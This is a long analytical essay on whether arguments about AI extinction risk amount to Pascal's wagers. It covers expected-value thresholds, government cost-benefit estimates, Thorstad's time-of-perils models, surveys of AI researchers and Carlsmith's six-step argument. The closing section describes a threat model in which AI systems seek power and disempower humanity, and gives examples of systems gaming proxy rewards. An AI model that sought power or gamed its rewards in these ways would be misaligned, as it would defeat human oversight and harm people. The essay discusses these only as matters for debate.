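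Everyday precautions are a better test of whether a one-in-a-million chance is too small to bother with. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off. Skipping a rehearsal would almost certainly not lead to a crash, but passengers would be right to object if a pilot did it.

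Many precautions also look more important when you add them up. Suppose that crossing a road without looking carries an 8 in a million chance of serious injury. Someone who did it once a day for 60 years would have about a 1 in 6 chance of being hurt. An AI catastrophe could happen only once, so it involves no such repetition. Asteroid defence is more like the AI case. An impact large enough to threaten humanity has perhaps a 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million chance of happening in a given century. One astronomer's chance of preventing it is even smaller, yet most people seem glad that somebody is looking for dangerous asteroids.

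Kokotajlo (2018) concludes that it is difficult to find a rule against projects with long-term aims that wouldn't also count against wearing seat belts, voting or building safer nuclear reactors. The comparison is persuasive for probabilities of about one in a million, but it doesn't help anyone who argues from Bostrom's 10⁻²⁰, because no ordinary precaution guards against a risk that small.

Fastening a seat belt also takes only a second, whereas a career takes decades. One EA Forum commenter cited the estimate of 50 in a million and said that spending his working life on such a chance still seemed "pretty Pascalian", as he wouldn't devote his life to a religion at those odds even for an infinite reward. Another asked whether he would say that of a lottery with the same odds, 1 in 20,000, and a positive expected return. He replied that it depended on how much of his time and money he had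 to stake. He didn't think the objection applied to voting, or to working on nuclear policy alongside other things, but he thought it did apply to a whole career in nuclear policy.

It is reasonable not to want to spend your life on something that will fail 19,999 times in 20,000. But on this view the same probability can be acceptable or Pascalian depending on how much you give up, so the complaint is really about risking so much on one outcome. Someone who feels this way could give part of their time or income instead.

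### Adding up small chances

Wiblin also objects to ignoring chances below a threshold. Under such a rule, one person might have to avoid a project that a group of 100 should go ahead with, the same inconsistency as in Kosonen's example of the asteroid defences.

In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen discusses this problem as a reply to what she calls the No Difference Argument. According to this argument, your chance of affecting whether an existential catastrophe occurs is so small that you should treat it as zero. She considers it the strongest of three arguments against longtermism that rely on discounting small probabilities. At Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, you would treat even the optimistic figure of 50 in a million as zero.

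She replies that those who discount small chances face a dilemma. If they ignore what other people will do, they let the asteroid hit. If they take it into account, they should notice that everyone working on existential risk together has a chance of preventing a catastrophe that is well above the threshold, and then the No Difference Argument fails.

A commenter on the *Summary* objected that you can decide only what you will do, so a probability that depends on thousands of other people's choices doesn't describe any option you have. This is a fair objection to telling someone who discounts small chances to reason as if choosing for the whole group. It makes no difference to someone who maximises expected value, because they already count a personal chance of one in a million in full.

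In a comment quoted under *Pascal's Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs*, Yudkowsky also says that when a large effort either succeeds or fails, each extra dollar has only a small chance of mattering. Contributing would be Pascal's wager only if the whole route to safety had a tiny probability of success. For Thornley's coin, that route has to be the stranger's, because humanity has a 50 per cent chance of heaven without him.

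We can roughly apply this distinction by adding up the chances of many contributions. One of Kokotajlo's readers supposed that humanity will spend $70 billion on existential risk over 20 years, enough for ten million grants of $7,000. If each grant has an independent 1 in 10 million chance of saving humanity, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. If each has a 1 in a trillion chance, the combined chance is only about 1 in 100,000. If each contribution has Bostrom's 10⁻²⁰ chance, even eight billion of them have a combined chance of less than 1 in 10 billion.

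The mugger fails the same test however many people pay him. He either has magical powers or he doesn't, so if a billion people each hand over a wallet, they all win or they all lose. The chance that anyone wins is no better than it was when the first person paid. Donors to a single AI safety project are partly in this position, because if its approach is mistaken, a thousand more donations won't make it work. Donors who support many different approaches are closer to the asteroid case.

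### When the work could make things worse

The stranger in Thornley's example either fixes the coin or does nothing. A commenter on the EA Forum pointed out that work on AI safety could also cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent, and Thornley agreed that the calculation should include this chance.

A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* lists several ways that safety work could do harm. Researchers may reassure decision-makers about systems that aren't safe, publish ideas that help someone build dangerous ones, or fix small faults that would otherwise have served as a warning. The commenter also quotes Michael Nielsen's suggestion that one of the biggest effects of concern about AI risk was to lead to the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, and so to speed up the technology.

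The post's author answers that the bad effects would have to be "pretty darn negative" to outweigh the good ones, given what is at stake. But if the work might cause the extinction it might also prevent, the bad effects need only be as probable as the good ones to cancel them, however many lives are at stake. Suppose a project will either lower the risk by one in a million or raise it by the same amount. If you are 60 per cent confident that it will lower the risk, it saves 1,600 lives in expectation, a fifth of the 8,000 it would save if you were certain. At 50 per cent the expected gain is zero, and at 45 per cent there is an expected loss of 800 lives.

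The baseline risk matters here in a way that it didn't for the coin. You can prevent a catastrophe only if it was going to happen, and you can cause one only if it wasn't. Let h be the chance that your action causes a catastrophe that would otherwise not have happened. The net reduction in risk is then

r × q − (1 − r) × h

The table assumes a project with a 10 in a million chance (q) of preventing a catastrophe if one is coming, and a 1 in a million chance (h) of causing one if none is coming.

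| Baseline risk | Chance of preventing the catastrophe | Chance of causing it | Expected lives among 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.1 in a million | 0.99 in a million | −7,120 |
| 10 per cent | 1 in a million | 0.9 in a million | 800 |
| 50 per cent | 5 in a million | 0.5 in a million | 36,000 |

Two donors could therefore agree about everything the project might do and still disagree about whether to fund it. A donor who puts the baseline risk at 1 per cent should want the project stopped, while one who puts it at 50 per cent should want it to grow.

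## What changes when the stated risk from AI is 10 per cent?

If AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction this century, the lives of people alive today are enough to justify a large effort to reduce the risk, without any appeal to astronomical stakes. Researchers dispute whether such estimates are credible.

### How many lives must be at stake?

Suppose a government could eliminate a risk, but doing so would be as bad as losing 1,000 lives. By expected value, it should act if the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the number of lives at stake exceeds 1,000. The break-even number of lives is therefore 1,000 divided by the probability.

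| Probability of the catastrophe | Lives that must be at stake | As a share of the 8 billion people alive today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10¹⁸ | 10²¹ | 125 billion times as many |
| 1 in a million | 10⁹ | one eighth |
| 1 per cent | 100,000 | 1 in 80,000 |
| 10 per cent | 10,000 | 1 in 800,000 |

In the first row, you can reach the number only by counting future people, so you can reject the argument by denying that people who may never exist count for so much. In the other rows, the argument doesn't depend on far-future lives. It stops depending on them at a probability of about 1 in 8 million, and a 10 per cent risk is 800,000 times that.

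Changing the decision rule also does little to justify ignoring a 10 per cent risk. Buffon's threshold lets you ignore only chances below 1 in 10,000. A ceiling on value would have to be very low to make 8 billion deaths hardly worse than 10,000 deaths.

The table assumes that the government can remove the whole risk. If it could remove only a thousandth of a 10 per cent risk, its chance of making the difference would be 1 in 10,000, and 10 million lives would have to be at stake, which is still far fewer than 8 billion. An individual's share of the reduction is even smaller, by a wide margin.

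The mathematician Gowers (2026) uses the same arithmetic in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* He writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. He then founded an institute for mathematicians who want to do the same. Gowers explains that he joined its advisory panel because he didn't know how worried he ought to be.

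In that total, 0.1 per cent means a tenth of a percentage point (0.001 × 8.2 billion people). If mathematicians instead removed a thousandth of a 10 per cent risk, they would save about 820,000 lives in expectation, still a great many for one small institute. The weak point in both calculations is the assumption that mathematicians can achieve such a reduction. Gowers doesn't argue that they can, and he reports Tsimerman's view that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more, especially in the short term.

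### Ordinary probabilities

The blog post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* identifies two problems with arguments based on a one-in-a-sextillion chance. People can't reason reliably about numbers that small, and at that scale countless other remote possibilities matter just as much, as in Balfour's example of Pascal choosing a grocery shop.

Neither defect affects a risk of 10 per cent, or the post's own guess of 1 per cent. If your library gives away ice cream one day a week and you have forgotten which day, the chance that it is today is about 14 per cent. That is far from infinitesimal, and you might well drop in to check.

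The post also compares AI with other new technologies. People who work on malaria vaccines or sodium-ion batteries don't think their products might kill everyone, and the chance that they would is small enough to call Pascalian. Many people who work on AI do think it might kill everyone, and the post concludes that this justifies strict regulation. That conclusion also assumes that regulation would lower the risk enough to outweigh its drawbacks. But the comparison does answer the objection that the same worry applies equally to vaccines.

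Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, argues in *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* that if Pascal's mugging justified ignoring everything improbable, it would be fine to play Russian roulette with a gun of more than ten chambers. He suggests that people should think again if they dismiss a risk as a mugging when its probability is above roughly 1 in 10,000, which is also Buffon's threshold.

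He has also never heard anyone describe the worry that the war in Ukraine could turn nuclear as a Pascal's wager. He thinks people use the label when a conclusion would require them to change their lives. This fits the EA Forum commenter who accepted long odds for voting but not for a whole career.

### The *Challenger* launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded after launch, killing its seven crew. Cold weather had caused the O-ring seals in its booster rockets to fail. Engineers at Thiokol, their supplier, had foreseen the danger and spent hours the day before arguing for a delay. A NASA manager asked them, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

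In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) uses the Challenger space shuttle accident to argue that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before you can safely ignore it. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the accident inquiry, found that engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. At the engineers' figure, the expected death toll from a launch with seven people aboard is 0.07, compared with 800 million from a 10 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people.

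Price thinks AI should meet a much stricter safety standard than the shuttle did, and suggests using that of commercial aviation. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one in 10 million flights. He offers this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten the species, and a 10 per cent risk is a million times higher.

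He infers that the burden of proof falls on those who want to dismiss the danger. Suppose you are 99 per cent sure that the arguments for AI risk are worthless, but think the risk would be 10 per cent if you were wrong. Your overall credence in catastrophe is then at least 0.1 per cent, which is 10,000 times the aviation figure. To get below the aviation figure, you would have to be more than 99.9999 per cent sure.

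Price considers the objection that his principle leads to Pascal's mugging, since it might prohibit almost anything if the potential catastrophe is large enough. He grants that the objection is reasonable, but says it is beside the point for AI because the claimed probabilities are very far from tiny.

The objection weakens the principle more than he allows. Suppose that a serious accident kills 200 people, so that each flight causes 0.00002 deaths in expectation. If the acceptable chance of a disaster falls in proportion to the number of people at risk, the acceptable chance of killing 8 billion is about 1 in 400 trillion. That is only 25 times the probability that Bostrom's Pascal gave to the mugger keeping his promise. But a 10 per cent risk is too high wherever the limit is set, so the case for taking it seriously doesn't depend on how low the limit should be.

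As Price points out, the *Challenger* case also differs from AI. The engineers who gave the warning had designed the part that failed, and an institution that could stop the launch was listening to them. It could simply have waited for warmer weather. No single body can postpone AI like that. The principle also requires only that you take a risk seriously, and doesn't specify what to do about it.

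### What a government would pay

Governments already have a method for deciding how much to spend on reducing risks to life. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley, 2024) applies it to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. The paper uses Ord's estimate of a 10 per cent existential risk from AI over the next century. Combining this with 3 per cent for pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war gives a total risk of about 17 per cent a century, or 1.85 per cent a decade. The paper defines a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, more than five in nine of the world's population. An American's chance of dying in one within ten years is therefore about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

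They then propose a programme of vaccines, pathogen monitoring, arms control and AI safety research that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would fall by 0.055 points, so across 330 million people the programme would save

0.00055 × 330,000,000 = 181,500 American lives

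in expectation. US agencies put a price on such reductions by looking at what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk of death. The lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses is $7 million per life saved, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays at the start and receives the whole benefit ten years later. Discounting at 7 per cent a year, the highest rate the government recommends, still leaves $646 billion. About 80 per cent of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the programme is worth its cost even if nobody else counts.

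Most of these assumptions are cautious, but the 0.1-point reduction is a judgement. The paper claims that, of all the worlds that fit our evidence, the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every 1,000. This explains what the figure means but gives little evidence for it. The programme would still break even if the reduction were about 0.06 points. At most $10 billion of the spending is for AI, and on the same assumptions that part would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000. A 10 per cent risk over a century is about 1 per cent over a decade, so the AI spending would need to remove only one part in 700 of that decade's risk.

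Shulman and Thornley also explain why a government should prefer this argument to one from astronomical stakes, even if future people matter a great deal. The argument from astronomical stakes would justify imposing extreme burdens on people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk, as Tarsney complained. A government that followed it might have to pay scientists large salaries to stop working on anything slightly dangerous, or keep trained survivors in sealed colonies underground, and voters would soon throw that government out. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lower existential risk by almost as much, and that voters would accept it.

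The economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He notes that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than annual GDP per person, and if the risk is spread over two decades, it could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year, provided the spending works. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

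You can't simply multiply these numbers by ten for a risk of 10 per cent, because the $10 million figure comes from choices about much smaller risks. The result would be $1 million per person, or more than a decade's output, which few people could pay. Jones's full model supports more modest spending, of at least 1 per cent of GDP a year in most of its scenarios, while placing no value on future generations.

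*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates what a benevolent planner would pay to eliminate the risk from AI if nobody could stop AI from being developed. Even at a risk of 1 per cent, the very bottom of the range among AI experts, the planner would give up at least 10 per cent of all consumption every year. The paper concludes that the world's underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal", but this follows only if real spending on safety would remove a fair share of the risk.

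### Why a higher risk can make the future worth less

None of these calculations depends on counting future generations. Thorstad (2023) shows in *High risk, low reward* that counting them does not always make the case for reducing the risk overwhelming, and that a higher risk does not always make the case stronger.

In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r, and you can affect the risk only in your own century. A century's value counts only if humanity survives that century.

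If humanity survives this century, it gains v for this century, another v with probability (1 − r) for the next, and so on:

v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r

The chance of surviving this century is (1 − r), so the world today is worth (1 − r) × v/r. Now suppose that you cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of surviving rises by f × r, so the gain is

f × r × v/r = f × v

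The gain from halving this century's risk is the same whatever the starting risk, because r cancels. At a risk of 20 per cent, surviving the century is worth v/0.2, or 5v, where v is the value of one century, so the world is worth 0.8 × 5v = 4v. Halving this century's risk to 10 per cent raises that to 0.9 × 5v = 4.5v, a gain of half a century's value. Halving a risk of 2 per cent gains the same amount. Removing this century's risk altogether gains v, the most that any action in the model can achieve.

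| Risk per century | Value of surviving this century | Gain from halving this century's risk | Gain from cutting it by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 5v | 0.5v | 0.05v |
| 10 per cent | 10v | 0.5v | 0.1v |
| 2 per cent | 50v | 0.5v | 0.5v |
| 1 per cent | 100v | 0.5v | 1v |

When the risk is high, there is more danger to remove, but the people you save will probably not survive long. These two effects cancel if you remove a given fraction of the risk. If you remove a given number of percentage points, as in the last column, only the second effect remains, so a higher risk estimate lowers the value of your work.

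The value of a century of human existence, v, is still large. If 8 billion people are alive at a time and each lives 100 years, v is 8 billion lives, so removing a tenth of the risk is worth 800 million lives. Thorstad accepts that some efforts may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today, and his argument does little to weaken the case for them. But the model rules out astronomical value. A reduction of 10⁻²⁰ was worth 10³⁰ lives on Bostrom's assumptions, whereas in this model, at a risk of 20 per cent, the same reduction is worth less than a billionth of a life.

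In the model, a higher risk also shifts the benefits towards the present. The share of the total gain, f × v, that falls within this century equals the risk, r, so it is a hundredth at a risk of 1 per cent and a fifth at 20 per cent.

More favourable assumptions still leave the gains small when the risk is high. If the value of each century grows linearly, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, removing a tenth of a 20 per cent risk gains only 0.5v. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the gain is 4.5v, compared with nearly 50,000v at a risk of 0.2 per cent. Even cutting the risk by 90 per cent in every future century would gain only 45v if the risk started at 20 per cent.

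### A time of perils

The most promising reply is that the risk won't stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" between learning how to destroy themselves and learning to control that power, and that those that get through it are much safer.

Suppose that the danger lasts only for this century, and that the risk in every later century is s. Surviving this century is then worth v/s instead of v/r, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains

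f × r × v/s

The r no longer cancels out, so a higher risk today makes the work of reducing it more valuable, as most people expected. If today's risk is 10 per cent and later risk is 0.01 per cent, removing a tenth of today's risk gains 100v, compared with 0.1v in the constant-risk model.

The perilous period has to be short for the gain to be large. If it lasts N centuries, humanity must also survive the other N − 1, and each of those multiplies the gain by about (1 − r). With a risk of 20 per cent a century during the perils and 0.1 per cent a century afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk gains 16v if the perils last two centuries, 2.8v if they last ten and 0.1v if they last fifty. (The text of *High risk, low reward* gives 160v for the first case, but its formula and table give 16v.) For a period of N centuries, the gain is greatest when the risk per century is about 1/N.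 Above that level, greater pessimism about the risk lowers the gain.

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, so would do better to enjoy the time left.

He thinks the usual reasons for expecting safety are inconclusive. Humanity may grow wiser, but nobody has shown how this would cut the risk by a factor of thousands. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but safety benefits the whole world, so each country has an incentive to leave others to pay for it. Settling other planets protects against asteroids, but it would do little in the near future against a hostile superintelligence. He sets aside the suggestion that matters most for the risk from AI, which is that AI itself could end the time of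 perils, because it raises too many questions for one paper.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the EA Forum, contrasts nuclear war, which is a danger for as long as the weapons exist, with the arrival of superintelligent AI, which is more like a single trial. Superintelligent AI may prove impossible, or it may arrive once and leave humanity alive, and in either case much of the danger could be over. A benign system might even suppress the other risks permanently. The post puts the probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 per cent. A reader who asked why it wasn't 0.5 or 50 per cent was told that the figure was a subjective judgement.

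The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) that even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, so it isn't enough for Thorstad to show that the time of perils hypothesis is unproven.

He is right about the logic, but the result depends on how safe the later centuries are. If the risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and 0.01 per cent a century after that, removing a tenth of this century's risk would gain 160v, so a 1 per cent credence in this scenario contributes 1.6v. That is 16 times the gain in the constant-risk model, but hardly astronomical. If the later risk were one in 10 million a century, low enough for humanity to last about a billion years, the same credence would contribute 1,600v, or about 13 trillion lives.

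In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a blog post of December 2025, Thorstad answers that time-of-perils stories combine several strong claims. Risk must be very high now, fall within a few centuries by a factor of 10,000 or more, and stay low for perhaps a billion years. He sees no reason to start by giving all these claims together a probability of 1 per cent. He adds that anyone can invent a scenario with vast stakes, such as everybody having to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and that most such scenarios deserve negligible credence. Chappell replies in the comments that the carols scenario is far less credible than the time of perils, and that Thorstad's published paper called the case for the time of perils inconclusive, not negligible.

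The risk needn't fall as suddenly as Thorstad's list implies. A commenter on *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* withdrew an objection after realising that the future stays enormously valuable even if the risk in the Nth century falls only as 1/N. If the risk were 20 per cent in the first century, 10 per cent in the second, 2 per cent in the tenth and so on, humanity would have about a 3 per cent chance of lasting a billion years. With a constant risk of 20 per cent per century, it would have about a 1 per cent chance of lasting 2,000 years. A gradual decline is easier to believe than a sudden drop, but it still requires an explanation of why the risk would keep falling for so long.

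Defenders who rely on a low credence in a vast future are again multiplying small probabilities by enormous values. Thorstad quotes Bentham's Bulldog, who reruns Bostrom's calculation with only a 0.01 per cent credence in the 10⁵² lives and still gets 10²⁸. That calculation doesn't use the baseline risk, so a high baseline risk doesn't answer the charge of Pascal's mugging.

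## How far can high estimates of AI risk be trusted?

The case for acting on a 10 per cent risk doesn't depend on astronomical stakes, so the argument is mostly about whether the evidence supports an estimate that high. People also misunderstand each other because they use the same percentage for different outcomes over different periods.

### Who says 10 per cent?

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports answers from the October 2023 round, which covered 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. The 1,321 who answered this version of the question gave a median estimate of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2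 per cent.

AI Impacts collected the answers for its latest round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent for the same question. The median doubled, while the mean rose by about two points. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10 per cent. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quotes the 2023 paper's finding that 41 to 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, already put the chance at around 10 per cent or higher. In the 2024 round, with the wordings combined, 51 per cent did.

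The best-known individual estimate dates from 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed, writing, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He was speaking for himself, not the company, and considers the risk from present models low (Financial Express, *‘AI could kill all humans’*).

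The same week, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, told the BBC that 10 per cent within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). The table adds two higher figures from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), which attributes the second to a press report.

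| Who | When | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | 10% "not unreasonable" |
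| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | By October 2026 | Human extinction | None stated | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | September 2026 | Human extinction | 3 years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Hubinger's figure is much more alarming than the researchers' median of 10 per cent, because their question covered all of the future and included outcomes in which people survive but lose all power. His figure is also about ten times as high as Ord's 10 per cent over a century, if Ord's risk is spread evenly. If Hubinger's risk continued at the same rate for a century, humanity would have only about a 35 per cent chance of surviving (0.9¹⁰). He may instead think the danger is concentrated in the next few years, in which case he and Ord disagree partly about timing.

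Professional forecasters tend to be less worried about AI than specialists are. The Forecasting Research Institute compared specialists with superforecasters, people who have an unusually good record of prediction. The specialists' estimates of the risk were roughly ten times as high, as Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

### What moves the survey answers

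AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The first is general, the second covers only the next 100 years, and the third asks about extinction or disempowerment that results from human inability to control advanced AI. In 2023 the median answer was 5 per cent for the first two versions and 10 per cent for the third. But losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so a disaster from that cause can't be more probable than an AI disaster of any kind. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

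Questions about timing produce a larger inconsistency. In the 2024 round, researchers gave even odds that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the even-odds date was 2098. Portfolio reports that the survey team can't fully explain the 56-year gap.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the most striking effect of wording, found in a 2023 test. The experimenters first gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than those to the usual question. That change would turn 5 per cent into about 1 in 20 million. In the earlier example of a government, saving people alive today would then no longer justify a cost equal to 1,000 lives,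 so the argument would have to count future generations too.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies that she knows of only one such result. She argues that someone whose real guess was one in a million would write 0 or 1 per cent and would be unlikely to write 5. And researchers who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines give figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who have thought less about them. This is a good defence of answers of 5 per cent or more, but not of answers of 1 per cent.

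Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many take an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some tell respondents to assume machines will eventually outperform people at every task. The three extinction questions don't include that assumption, so this objection applies to other questions. His broader point, that asking about extinction suggests it is a real possibility, is harder to dismiss. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. But a researcher could think extinction has a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about something more likely.

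Survey estimates also depend on who responds. For the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10 per cent. If those who did not respond are much less worried, the median for the whole field could be far lower.

AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that fear of AI skewed who took part in its survey. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate of the risk as everyone else, 5 per cent. These people are unlikely to have taken part because they were afraid of AI, but their agreement with the others also makes the figure look less like the product of expertise. Dietterich doubts that most respondents carried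 out a careful risk analysis.

The invitation list has gaps too. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, points out that it leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to, are probably also underrepresented. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract people optimistic about what the field can achieve.

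Self-selected audiences can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a talk at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent before it began. They were answering an adapted version of the AI Impacts question that asked about "unimpeded" AI advances, which may account for some of the difference.

The latest AI Impacts answers were also nearly two years old when they appeared. In that survey, 34 per cent of respondents said they would be most optimistic if AI developed more slowly. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The questions differ, so the figures don't measure a trend, but opinion may well have moved.

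Asking a chatbot doesn't provide an independent estimate. Kauk put the general AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median of 10 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of the models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, while the middle 90 per cent of the researchers in 2023 answered between 0 and 70 per cent. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18 per cent of their explanations. Kauk thinks they are probably repeating an average of what people have written, so getting the same answer from several chatbots mostly shows what is in their training data.

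### Estimating something that has never happened

Insurers can price house fires because houses burn down every year. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects to Hubinger's figure on the grounds that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. A listener who hears "10 per cent" from the head of an alignment team will assume that the figure rests on more evidence than it does.

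Waiting won't test the figure very well either. Suppose one person puts the risk of human extinction by 2036 at 10 per cent and another puts it at 1 per cent. The first gives survival a probability of 90 per cent and the second 99 per cent, so survival would favour the second forecast by only 1.1 to 1, and after extinction nobody would be left to compare them.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, makes a similar complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, saying that scientific claims have to be open to disproof. Scoring people's predictions of nearer events is a partial remedy. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, the Forecasting Research Institute collects specific predictions about AI and measures their accuracy over time. This can identify people who understand how fast AI is improving,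 but it can't establish that they also know what a system far more capable than any person would do.

A good theory can sometimes take the place of a track record. In 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project wondered whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reactions could release energy faster than the air would lose it, and found that they couldn't. The first test went ahead in 1945. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* presents this as a model for people who warn about AI.

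Bethe and his colleagues checked the danger before anyone set off a bomb, and their result gave the project a reason to proceed. By the same standard, an AI company would need a calculation showing that its next system is safe, and nobody knows how to do one. The physicists had equations for the reaction, but no comparably precise theory predicts how a very capable AI would behave, so neither the people who put the risk at 10 per cent nor those who put it at zero have a calculation to support their estimate.

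### An argument in six steps

What exists instead is a chain of informal reasoning. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a leading version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which makes six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
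3. Building systems with the right goals will be much harder than building ones that merely seem good enough to use.
4. Some systems with the wrong goals will seek power over people.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

If each of the six claims is 70 per cent likely given that the ones before it are true, the probability that all six are true is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent. It would be 53 per cent if each claim were 90 per cent likely, and 1.6 per cent if each were 50 per cent likely. People who differ only moderately about each claim can therefore reach very different overall estimates.

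Thorstad disputes the usual support for the third and fourth claims, the instrumental convergence thesis. This is, roughly, the thesis that power is useful for almost any goal, so agents with many different goals will seek it. He accepts that power is useful. But money would also help him with many of his goals, and he still wouldn't rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. For the fifth claim to hold, an AI would have to want power so much, and care so little about anything else, that it would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it.

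Defenders answer that training can go wrong. Designers often reward a rough substitute for what they want. One system, rewarded for having fewer dry tomato plants in view, learned to put a bucket over its head. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a machine that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everybody tumours to run more trials. Thorstad replies that the real examples come from simple systems, and that language models understand instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everybody tumours, and it refused on moral grounds.

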